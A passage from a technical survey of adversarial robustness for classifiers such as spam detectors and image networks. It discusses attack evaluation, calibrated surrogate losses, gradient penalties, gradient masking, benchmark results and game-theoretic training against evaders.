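| 20-step BETA | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

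At the end of training, the 10-step BETA network was 45.39% accurate under the 10-step PGD attack, compared with 39.90% for the standard network. The BETA network lost 0.3 points of accuracy under this attack between its best and last versions, while TRADES and MART, two other forms of adversarial training, lost 5.5 and 8.0 points.

Most of this advantage disappears if the designer saves the best version of each network during training. Under APGD, the best standard network was 44.36% accurate and the best 10-step BETA network 44.32%. The best 20-step BETA network did slightly better, at 45.27%. BETA also takes considerably more computing time than PGD for the same number of steps, because it runs a separate search for each of the nine rivals. Saving the best version only requires some validation images.

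The size of the gap at the end of training also depends on the attack. For the last standard network, APGD left more images correctly classified than plain PGD, although APGD is meant to be stronger. Accuracy under any attack can only overestimate true robustness, so the lowest accuracy is the most informative. Across all the attacks tested, including a 40-step version of PGD, the lowest accuracies for the last networks were 39.45% with standard training and 44.12% with 10-step BETA. For the best networks, they were 43.64% and 44.32%.

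The one-step row shows that accuracy against a weak training attack can be misleading. At the end of training, this network was 94.22% accurate against the one-step attack it had trained on, but it misclassified every test image under APGD.

The results also roughly indicate how often a loss maximiser misses a successful attack. Against the best standard network, accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower under 10-step BETA than under 10-step PGD, though part of this difference may come from BETA's extra searches. Against the last standard network, BETA did no better than PGD.

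Robey and colleagues used BETA to attack nine of the most robust networks on a public leaderboard. BETA's accuracy estimates were within 0.17 points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster on average. However, a targeted attack in AutoAttack did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks. People who evaluate image classifiers had therefore already largely dealt with this problem by using attacks that aim for a particular wrong class.

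### Whether a convex loss can minimise robust error

A two-class detector avoids the problem of missed attacks, but minimising its worst-case surrogate loss may still not minimise its robust error. Robust error is the share of inputs for which some movement within the budget causes a misclassification. A surrogate loss is consistent for robust error if minimising its expected value also minimises robust error. Calibration is a weaker condition that applies to one input at a time. Bartlett and colleagues' guarantee for ordinary error does not carry over to robust error.

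Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for robust error with linear detectors. They considered detectors with weights of Euclidean length 1 and no bias, so an attacker with budget ε can change a score by at most ε.

The difficulty arises when an input is equally likely to be malicious or benign. Its expected surrogate loss at score s is the average of loss(s) and loss(−s). For a convex loss, no score gives a lower average than s = 0. But a score of zero is the most vulnerable to attack, because a small change in the score causes an error whichever label is correct. The table shows this for ε = 0.5. The ramp loss is min(1, max(0, (1.6 − m)/2)), where m is the margin. It slopes down like the hinge loss but is capped at 1, so it is not convex.

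| Score | Robust error | Logistic loss | Hinge loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.81 | 1 | 0.65 |

The logistic loss favours the worse score and the hinge loss is indifferent, while this ramp loss favours the better one. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama found that suitably shifted ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated. (The sigmoid loss is a smooth curve that also levels off at both ends.)

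Including the attack in a convex loss, as adversarial training does, is not enough to fix this. Awasthi and colleagues proved that worst-case convex losses are not calibrated for several common families of models, including neural networks with one hidden layer. The problem also remains if only malicious inputs move. If evaders lower the score of the malicious copy of the same uncertain input by 0.5, the average logistic loss is lowest when the score before the attack is 0.25, where the loss is 0.826. At this score, the detector raises a false alarm on the benign copy and misses the malicious one. At a score of 0, the loss is higher, at 0.834, but the detector gets only the malicious copy wrong.

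These examples depend on inputs for which both labels are almost equally likely. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama also proved that the hinge loss is calibrated for linear detectors if one label is more likely than the other by at least some fixed amount for every input. The logistic loss needs a larger gap, and for ε = 0.5 the more likely label must have a probability above about 62% for every input. Whether a spam filter meets this condition depends on how well its features distinguish spam from legitimate messages.

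### Where the researchers disagree

In the original version of their paper, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama also claimed that calibrated losses are consistent. They withdrew the claim in the corrected version after Awasthi and colleagues disproved it with a counterexample. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear detectors on every data distribution, even if the loss is non-convex or includes the attack.

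They illustrated the problem with points spread evenly around a circle, a quarter of them with noisy labels, and an attacker who could move each point by 0.71. The best linear detector had a robust error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp or logistic loss gave a detector whose direction was about 37 degrees away from the best one, but its robust error was about 52.6%. A loss that is not consistent can therefore still give a detector nearly as robust as the best linear one.

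In another test, at least one detector had no robust error, but training with the hinge loss gave an error of 7.0%, and training with one of the calibrated ramp losses gave 7.8%. A different ramp loss, which the best detector could reduce to zero, gave no error. This matches a positive theorem in the same paper, which requires that the chosen family of models can reach the lowest possible values of both the robust error and the surrogate loss.

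The hinge result depends partly on the weights having a fixed length. If the weights can grow, and some linear detector withstands every attack on the training inputs, the designer can multiply its w and b by a number large enough that every worst-case margin exceeds 1. The worst-case hinge loss is then zero, and any detector with zero worst-case hinge loss has no robust error on the training data. The theoretical objection to convex losses is therefore most serious when the classes overlap under attack.

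*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result on convex losses from linear detectors to arbitrary score functions. It also criticised the definition of the zero-one loss in the earlier papers, which counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. A real detector has to make a decision at zero, and that decision is right for one of the labels. The paper warns that this small difference can lead to inaccurate results.

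They are also more hopeful about losses that are not convex. They identify a family of shifted losses that are calibrated for arbitrary score functions, and prove that these losses have a property close to consistency but weaker. This does not contradict the negative theorem of Awasthi and colleagues, which concerns linear detectors. Robey and colleagues describe Awasthi and colleagues as challenging the claim that no convex loss is calibrated, but the dispute was about definitions and the step from calibration to consistency, and the claim still held after the corrections. For future work, Robey and colleagues suggest analysing BETA using the margin-based consistency results of Frank and Niles-Weed (2023).

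The experimental evidence for calibrated losses is mixed. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama trained linear detectors to tell handwritten zeros from each of the other nine digits and measured robust error with ε = 0.1. Averaged over the nine pairs, the error was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for the sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss was calibrated, but it did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs. The ramp loss did best, but this is not evidence that calibration helps, because its shift was 0.5 and the paper's corrected condition for calibration requires a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

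### A weight penalty with a capped loss

With a different loss, a weight penalty can correspond exactly to an attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible. For the hinge loss, the penalty ρ‖w‖* matched a distributional attacker who could move the data by an average distance of ρ and wanted to maximise the loss. *Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2022) shows that if this attacker instead maximises the probability of an error, the defender's problem for a linear detector is equivalent to minimising a ramp loss with a penalty.

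The equivalence follows from a known formula for the worst-case error:

min over t > 0 of tρ + average of max(0, 1 − t·dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance that input i must move to cause an error, which is zero if the detector already gets it wrong. For a linear detector, dᵢ = max(0, yᵢf(xᵢ))/‖w‖*. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes neither the decisions nor these distances, so the designer can choose a scale at which ‖w‖* = t. Then t·dᵢ is simply max(0, yᵢf(xᵢ)), and the training problem becomes

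minimise over w, b the value of ρ‖w‖* + average of min(1, max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)))

The penalty is the same as before, but the hinge loss is now capped at 1. A missed attack adds 1 to the total however far its score falls below zero, so the attacker gains nothing by going past the threshold. The attacker uses the budget on the inputs closest to the threshold first. In the four-point example with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 0.0625, the attacker moves 6.25% of the total probability by one unit, which causes errors with probability 6.25%, equal to the value of the training objective.

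The cap also prevents outliers from dominating. On the earlier data set of 90 inputs near zero and 10 outliers, the hinge loss led to the detector f(x) = −x, which makes 90 mistakes. With the ramp loss and ρ = 0.001, that detector has an objective of 0.901, while f(x) = 100x makes 10 mistakes and has an objective of 0.2. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for a small enough ρ, the solution makes as few training mistakes as possible. Among the detectors that do so, it has the largest distance between the threshold and the nearest correctly classified input.

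This attacker can still move benign inputs, so the solution for the four points still has its threshold at 0. The general formula, however, allows an infinite cost for moving a benign input. A correctly classified benign input then has an infinite dᵢ and adds nothing, while a false alarm adds 1. The training objective becomes

ρ‖w‖* + (number of false alarms + Σ over malicious i of min(1, max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ))))/m

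where m is the number of training inputs. For the four points and any ρ below 0.5, the solution is w = 1/2 and b = 1/2, the same detector that doubling the weight on malicious inputs gave earlier. It stops both evaders without a false alarm. A weight penalty can thus give a detector that resists these evaders if the loss stops counting depth and the attacker leaves benign inputs alone. The budget is still pooled, though, so the objective can underestimate many evaders at once.

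The ramp loss is harder to optimise because it is not convex, so a search could stop before reaching the global minimum. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, standard descent methods on a smoothed version still appeared to find the global minimum. They also proved that, for a class of spherically symmetric distributions, such a method can stop only at the global minimum. The version with fixed benign inputs is even harder to optimise, because it counts false alarms with the zero-one loss.

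## Penalties on the gradients of neural networks

The exact results for weight penalties concern linear scores, for which ‖w‖* measures the sensitivity at every input. A neural network passes its input through several layers of weights with a nonlinear function in between, and no norm of those weights measures its sensitivity in the same way. Suppose a small network multiplies a feature by u, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by v. Changing the weights from u = v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1 raises the sum of their squares from 2 to 100.01 but leaves the score of every input unchanged.

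A network's sensitivity also varies from one input to another. Designers therefore penalise gradients, which measure how fast the loss or score changes around a particular input.

### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Write ℓ(x) for the loss on input x with its correct label, and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each feature. For a small movement δ,

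ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ

An attacker with an individual budget ε chooses the δ that makes the last term largest. By the definition of the dual norm, its maximum is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, so

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

Minimising the right-hand side over the training data is ordinary training plus a gradient penalty of strength ε. As with linear detectors, the correct norm for the penalty depends on the attack. For L∞ attacks, it is the L1 norm of the gradient.

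*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the gradient penalty to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) interprets a gradient penalty as arising from one-step adversarial training, in which the attack moves each input once in the direction given by the gradient.

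Many versions of the penalty square the gradient norm, which corresponds to a different attacker. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace the fixed budget with a term ‖δ‖²/(2c) that is subtracted from the attacker's gain for a movement δ, so a larger c favours larger movements. To first order, the attacker's best net gain is (c/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖*². This attacker weighs the rise in loss against the size of the movement, somewhat like the evader in Li and Vorobeychik's trade-off model, but still gains from any rise in the loss, whether or not the input gets past the classifier.

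Finlay and Oberman also work out when a small gradient guarantees safety. Let ℓ₀ be a level of loss below which the classifier is always right, and let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the linear approximation can underestimate the loss for movements up to ε. No movement within the budget can cause an error if

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε) < ℓ₀

The loss on the original input must therefore be well below ℓ₀, the gradient must be small, and the approximation must be accurate. Ordinary training reduces the loss and the penalty reduces the gradient, but neither directly controls the approximation error. Computing ω(ε) exactly is also impossible for most networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate it from samples and treat the resulting bound as a heuristic.

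### Penalties on scores, curvature and changes in output

Other penalties limit the Jacobian J or the Hessian H. The Jacobian contains the rates at which each class's score changes with each feature. The Hessian contains the rates at which each component of the loss gradient changes with each feature, so it measures the curvature of the loss.

| Penalty | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* or its square | First-order rise in the loss |
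| Jacobian | λ‖J‖², the sum of the squared entries of J | First-order change in the scores |
| Curvature | λ‖H‖, the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector | Second-order error of the linear approximation |
| TRADES | max over x′ within ε of loss(f(x′)·f(x)/λ) | Share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the threshold |

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, compare the first three penalties for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its score f(x) is exactly linear in a region around most inputs. Let p be the probability that a two-class network gives to the correct label. With cross-entropy, the Euclidean size of the loss gradient is (1 − p)‖∇f(x)‖ and the curvature is p(1 − p)‖∇f(x)‖². Both shrink as the network becomes more confident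 in the correct label, even if the score remains just as sensitive to the input. The Jacobian penalty has no factor that depends on p, and for a linear detector it reduces to the ordinary squared weight penalty.

A multi-class network decides by comparing scores, so the cross-Lipschitz penalty limits the gradients of the differences between scores rather than of the scores themselves. Guo and colleagues prove that this penalty is equivalent to a Jacobian penalty, at suitable strengths, for two-class networks when training adjusts only the last layer. In their experiments, the two penalties also gave similar robustness when training adjusted the whole network.

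TRADES comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from the same split of robust error into ordinary and boundary errors that Vilucchio and colleagues used. For two classes, the training objective is

average of loss(y·f(x)) + max over x′ within ε of loss(f(x′)·f(x)/λ)

The second term compares the network's output at x′ with its output at x and does not use the label. If any x′ in range falls on the other side of the threshold, the product f(x′)·f(x) is negative. For a loss that is at least 1 at zero, such as the hinge, the second term is then at least 1, so its average is an upper bound on the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues separate the two terms so a designer can trade accuracy against robustness. In their example, inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, alternately malicious and benign.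 A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that flags everything is wrong on half of the inputs, with or without an attack.

TRADES still assumes an attacker who is not specifically trying to evade detection, because its second term also covers benign inputs and attacks that the detector already misses. In the four-point example with a budget of 1.5, λ = 1 and the hinge loss, the TRADES objective is 3 for the detector with w = 1 and b = 0, and 6 for the detector with w = 4 and b = 3, which stops both evaders. All of that 6 comes from moving the benign input at −1 over the threshold, so TRADES ranks the two detectors in the wrong order, as the worst-case hinge loss can.

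### A confident input close to the threshold

Suppose a detector trained with the logistic loss gives a malicious input a score of 10, and the gradient of the score there has dual norm 20. The loss is log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.000045. Its gradient is the gradient of the score multiplied by 1 − p, which is also about 0.000045, so it has a norm of only 0.0009. With a budget of 1, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is

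0.000045 + 1 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.001

But if the score is linear over that distance, the attacker can lower it by 20, from 10 to −10, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e¹⁰), or about 10. The attacker needs only half the budget to reach the threshold, which is 10/20 = 0.5 away.

Adding curvature improves the estimate, but it is still inaccurate. The table also shows the distance each calculation gives to the threshold, where the loss reaches log 2.

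| Calculation | Worst loss with budget 1 | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate from the loss | 0.001 | about 760 |
| Second-order estimate from the loss | 0.010 | 8.7 |
| Exact, for a linear score | 10 | 0.5 |

The second-order distance uses the formula of Guo and colleagues, who describe their result as a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks. The formula cannot be a guarantee for a confident prediction like this one, where it overstates the distance by a factor of 17. The score is exactly linear here, but the logistic loss is almost flat at a score of 10 and steep below zero. An estimate based on the loss's slope and curvature at 10 cannot account for that change.

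Finlay and Oberman's condition correctly gives no guarantee in this case, because ω(1) is about 10. They also apply their bound to a loss that is based on the difference between scores and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. For a two-class detector this loss is −y·f(x). It equals −10 at the input, its gradient has norm 20 and the approximation error is zero, so the bound gives the correct distance of 0.5. The bound is accurate here because this loss measures progress towards the threshold, which is also what an evader needs to know.

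A Jacobian penalty would be large for the steep score in this example, but a smaller gradient does not necessarily make evasion harder. Dividing every score by 10 reduces the gradient norm from 20 to 2, yet the input is still 0.5 from the decision boundary. For a roughly linear score, this distance is about the margin divided by the gradient norm, so the penalty helps only if training keeps the margin from shrinking as fast as the gradient.

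### How small gradients can hide an evasion

A network can also reduce the penalty on its loss gradient without becoming harder to evade. In the example above, doubling every score raises the margin to 20 and the norm of the score gradient to 40. The norm of the loss gradient falls from 0.0009 to 0.00000008, about 11,000 times smaller, but the threshold does not move. An attack that takes steps in proportion to this gradient would barely change the input, so it would miss an evasion that still exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

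A flat region can hide an evasion even from an attack that uses the score. Take a detector with one feature and the score

f(x) = min(1, 1 + 20(x − 0.95))

At x = 1 the score is 1 and small changes in x do not affect it, so the loss gradient, the Jacobian and the curvature are all zero. At x = 0.9 the score is 0 and the input passes. A ReLU network can represent this function exactly. The second term of TRADES would detect the problem if the search tried x′ = 0.9, but a search that follows the gradient from x = 1 would never move.

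This weakness misled researchers for several years. Finlay and Oberman give the example of defensive distillation, which changes how sharply a network converts scores into probabilities. One form pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, as in the doubling example. Another pushes them towards equality, which shrinks the gradients but also removes the gap between a correct and a wrong answer. Neither form makes the network harder to evade.

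Attack designers responded by changing what guides their attacks. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack used a loss that includes information about the decision boundary. Other attacks used no gradients, or searched beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reviewed a group of published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of these defences kept more than about 47% accuracy against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Finlay and Oberman report that the field then became sceptical of any defence based on small gradients.

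*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared image networks trained by reinforcement learning with conventionally trained ones. The apparent protection from reinforcement learning depended on the attack. The two kinds of network differed in accuracy by at most 4 percentage points under an L∞ attack that used only the sign of each gradient component, and by far more under an L2 attack that used the full gradient. The attacks also limit movement in different norms, which may account for part of the contrast between their results. Adding adversarial training gave protection against both attacks.

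Gradient penalties do not always cause masking. To check for it, Finlay and Oberman attacked 1,000 images with four methods and kept the smallest successful change to each image. One of the methods needs no gradients, and another searches farther from the original image. The penalised networks were still much more robust than an undefended one.

### Comparisons with adversarial training

Finlay and Oberman trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a squared L1 penalty on the loss gradient, which matches L∞ attacks. They compared these networks with others trained on seven-step attacks of two sizes. The table gives the percentage of images the networks classified correctly.

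| Training | No attack | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The paper describes adversarial training as better by about 5%. Against attacks of size 8/255, this holds for the network trained on the smaller attacks, but the network trained at 8/255 did 12.7 points better than the best penalised one, though its accuracy on unaltered images was lower. The results fit the derivation, since a first-order estimate should work best for small changes to the input.

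Double backpropagation is slow because it calculates the gradient of a gradient. A faster method moves each input a short distance in the direction of the loss gradient and measures how much the loss rises. This made training about 50% faster on CIFAR-10. It may also help with robustness, because the measured rise includes some of the error that the linear approximation leaves out.

The same method did poorly on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the stronger penalty, the network's top five predictions included the correct class for 47% of images under L∞ attacks of size 2/255, and for 4% at 8/255. That penalty used the L2 norm, which does not match L∞ attacks, and the experiment included no adversarially trained network for comparison.

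Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, with the matching L1 penalty and tested it with AutoAttack. They weighted the penalty at 1.5 times the value that the first-order formula gives for an attack of 4/255.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
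|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training, three steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, although the network trained only on unaltered images. The accuracy gap between the two methods widened from 0.4 points at the smallest budget to 4.5 points at 4/255, though the adversarially trained network might have done better at the smaller budgets if it had trained on smaller attacks. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking probably does not explain these results, because AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

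Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute earlier failures largely to ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero. They trained versions of ResNet-50, an older image network, that differed only in these units. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU version had 6.82% accuracy under attack and 16.94% without one. A version with GeLU units, a smooth alternative, reached 30.00% and 60.34%. Adversarial training worked with either unit, giving 31.60% and 32.64% under attack. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used ReLU units and still became considerably more robust, so the problem does not affect every version of the penalty. They measured the rise in loss over a short distance, which may have avoided some of the problem.

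There is less evidence about which penalty to choose. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned small networks to distinguish handwritten 7s from 1s, and the curvature penalty gave the most robust networks when it was reasonably strong. They did not test it with more than two classes, where it would have required approximations.

A newer variant, from *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), penalises the network's response along a few sensitive directions, recomputed at every training step. For inputs with 784 features, seven such directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial changes. Training took less computation than three-step adversarial training, but the paper's argument covers only small movements, and it reports a substantial difference from multi-step training at large budgets.

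### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives the accuracy of the top entry in each category. The last column shows how much accuracy on unaltered images the networks in each category lost, averaged over all entries, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

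| Data and attack | Leader, no attack | Leader, under attack | Average loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose rapidly for several years. Among the ten entries in *Auto-ART* (2026), it ranges from 43.21% for a network from 2020 to 70.69% for one from 2023. But Bunzel found no entry on the leaderboard newer than 2024, so it may not reflect the latest research. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel lists MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a network after training, as the leader in all four categories.

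The leading networks get their robustness mainly from adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes two large ImageNet networks trained on three-step attacks. Of the 24 top-ranked ImageNet entries in February 2025, three others were built on one of these two. The gradient penalty's 51.58% on ImageNet is more than 10 points below the current leader, but part of that gap comes from network size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that adversarial training gives 56.16% with the Swin Transformer size they used and 59.56% with the larger one.

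Penalties on the change in output have stayed in use longer than penalties on the loss gradient because they work as part of adversarial training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses TRADES as a baseline, along with two penalties on differences between the scores of paired inputs. An entry by Cui and colleagues uses a modified form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks this entry ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100.

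These rankings are an uncertain guide for a designer worried about evasion, because they count any wrong class as a success for the attacker and give every attacker the same budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, which is close to what Lowd and Meek's evader wants. This gives each network a curve of accuracy against budget. The curves can cross, and changing the budget changed the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under L2 attacks. Scionis and colleagues also point out that existing benchmarks do not cover sparse attacks, such as a spammer changing a few words.

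## Training against the evader's own objective

Norm and gradient penalties use a formula in place of the attacker. A designer can instead include the evaders in the training problem and minimise the adversarial risk. Training then becomes a Stackelberg game, which is much harder to solve because the algorithm has to compute how every evader would respond to each candidate detector.

### Prediction games

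*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) describes spam filtering as a game in which the learner chooses a filter first and the sender can take that filter into account when writing new emails. In their 2009 version, both sides chose at the same time. Neither version requires one side's gain to equal the other's loss.

To see how such a game changes training, suppose the sender wants a low score and pays for movement according to its squared Euclidean length. Given a linear detector, the sender minimises

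f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2τ)

where a larger τ makes changes cheaper. The best response is x′ = x − τw, which lowers the score by τ‖w‖². The hinge loss on a malicious input is then

max(0, 1 − f(x) + τ‖w‖²)

and the loss on benign inputs stays as it was. The attack has again become a weight penalty, but it is now squared, inside the hinge and applied only to malicious inputs. The training problem is still convex.

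In the four-point example with τ = 3/8, training with a weight penalty λ|w|, where λ is between 0 and 1, gives w = 4/3 and b = 1/3. The threshold moves from 0 to −0.25, which is the right direction because only the malicious inputs move. But the modelled sender at +1 moves by only half a unit, and a real evader with a budget of 1.5 can still pass. A detector with w = 4 and b = 3 would stop this evader, and it also has zero loss in the game. Its larger weight gives the modelled sender more reward for moving, so the sender moves by 1.5, and the detector still gives the altered message a score of 1. Training does not select this detector because its larger weight incurs a larger penalty.

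This sender gains from every fall in the score, even if the message never passes. A sender with the logistic loss log(1 + e^f(x′)) is somewhat closer to an evader, because the loss levels off once the score is well below zero. But this sender also gains when the score falls and stays above the threshold, even though the message is still blocked.

Games in which both sides choose simultaneously may also have several equilibria, so a designer who computes one can't be sure that the sender will play the matching strategy. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) observes that satisfying the known sufficient conditions for a unique equilibrium requires stronger regularisation of either the learner, through a heavier weight penalty, or the attacker, through a higher cost of making changes, which weakens the attack. The designer may therefore choose a penalty or an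 attack cost to guarantee a unique equilibrium, when the evaders' real costs should determine the choice.

Both of Brückner and Scheffer's games also assume that features can take any value, but many spam filters only record whether a word is present, so a sender cannot change a feature by a fraction of a unit. Li and Vorobeychik add that the games put strong restrictions on the loss and on the cost of evasion.

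### An exact method for binary features

Li and Vorobeychik designed their method for features that are 0 or 1, linear detectors, the hinge loss and an L1 penalty. They write the whole game as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs exactly if they are not too large.

The program contains a list of possible attacks, each a complete set of feature values. For each attacker and attack, a variable equals 1 if the attacker uses that attack and 0 if not, and each attacker uses exactly one. Another variable records whether an attack would pass the detector. The constraints require the attacker's choice to cost no more than any passing attack on the list. If the cheapest passing attack exceeds the budget, the loss uses the attacker's original message.

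The score of the chosen attack is a product of two unknowns, the choice and the weights, so linear constraints can't express it directly. But because the choice is either 0 or 1, a set of linear inequalities can replace the product exactly.

The full program would be enormous. With 30 binary features there are more than a billion possible messages, and each malicious training example is a separate attacker. Li and Vorobeychik reduce both numbers:

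1. Group the malicious training inputs into 100 clusters and treat the mean of each cluster as one attacker's preferred input.
2. Start with a short list of random attacks.
3. Solve the program to find the best detector when attackers can choose only from the list.
4. Compute each attacker's response to that detector and add it to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list stops changing.

The last three steps are an example of constraint generation. Most of the billion messages would never be any attacker's best choice, so the program can leave them out until a detector makes them attractive to an attacker.

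The method is exact only in a limited sense. The mean of several lists of zeros and ones usually contains fractions, so a cluster's representative may not correspond to any message a spammer could send. Step 4 is also approximate for the budget-limited evader, because finding the lowest-cost evasion is hard when features are binary. The algorithm Li and Vorobeychik use extends one by Lowd and Meek, which guarantees an attack with at most twice the minimum cost under the ordinary L1 cost. Suppose an evader has a budget of 5 and the lowest-cost evasion has a cost of 4. The algorithm might return one with a cost of 8, and training would then proceed as if this evader gives up.

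Even with these shortcuts, the method handles only dozens of features. A real spam filter may have thousands.

### Retraining on the evaders' responses

The retraining method described earlier works with any training algorithm and any model of the attacker. Each round finds how the evaders respond to the latest detector and adds those responses to the training data. The loop stops when a round produces no new responses.

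Suppose each evader in the four-point example makes the smallest change that passes, within a budget of 1.5. Each round of training uses the hinge loss with a weight penalty λ|w|, where λ is between 0 and 0.5. The benign inputs stay at −3 and −1.

| Round | Malicious inputs in the data | w | b | Threshold | Evader who starts at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | moves to 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | moves to −0.5 |
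| 3 | −0.5, 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.75 | gives up |

The evader at +3 never has enough budget to pass, so it stays where it is. The loop may also add copies of +1 and +3, but these already have zero loss and don't affect the result. The final detector is the same as the one produced earlier by training against the malicious inputs' worst movements, but here each round was ordinary penalised training, and all the information about the evaders came through the data.

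The proof that retraining bounds the optimal adversarial risk makes the earlier argument exact. Write A(w) for the adversarial risk of a detector and R(w) for the penalised loss on the final training set. Let ŵ be the last detector, with its bias included. Then for every w,

R(w) ≥ R(ŵ) ≥ A(ŵ) ≥ min A

The first inequality holds because ŵ minimises R. The second holds because, once the loop has stopped, R(ŵ) includes every term of A(ŵ). The last follows from the definition of a minimum.

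The bound can be loose. With λ = 0.1, the retraining objective in the example ends at 0.4, all of it from the penalty on w = 4. A detector with w just above 2 and b just above 1 has an adversarial risk of just over 0.2. Its threshold is slightly below −0.5, so the evader at +1 gives up and sends the original message, which gets a score of about 3. Retraining does not select this detector because the training set still contains the response at −0.5 from the second round, even though no evader facing this detector would send it.

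Li and colleagues say the proof requires the loop to end with nothing new to add, which it always does if evaders have a finite number of possible responses. In their experiments, the loop ended after 5 to 20 rounds. The designer must also keep every response at its full weight. The second inequality would no longer hold if the designer removed some responses to restore the original balance between malicious and benign examples, or replaced the original inputs with altered ones. Li and colleagues report that the growing share of malicious examples did not noticeably harm performance on unaltered data, although it might be expected to cause false alarms.

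The simulated response must also be the evader's unique best response. If a real evader can find a better attack than the simulated one, the training data may not contain it. The first inequality also requires training to find the global minimum of R, which is realistic for a linear detector with the hinge loss but not for a neural network.

### When the simulation may miss the best attack

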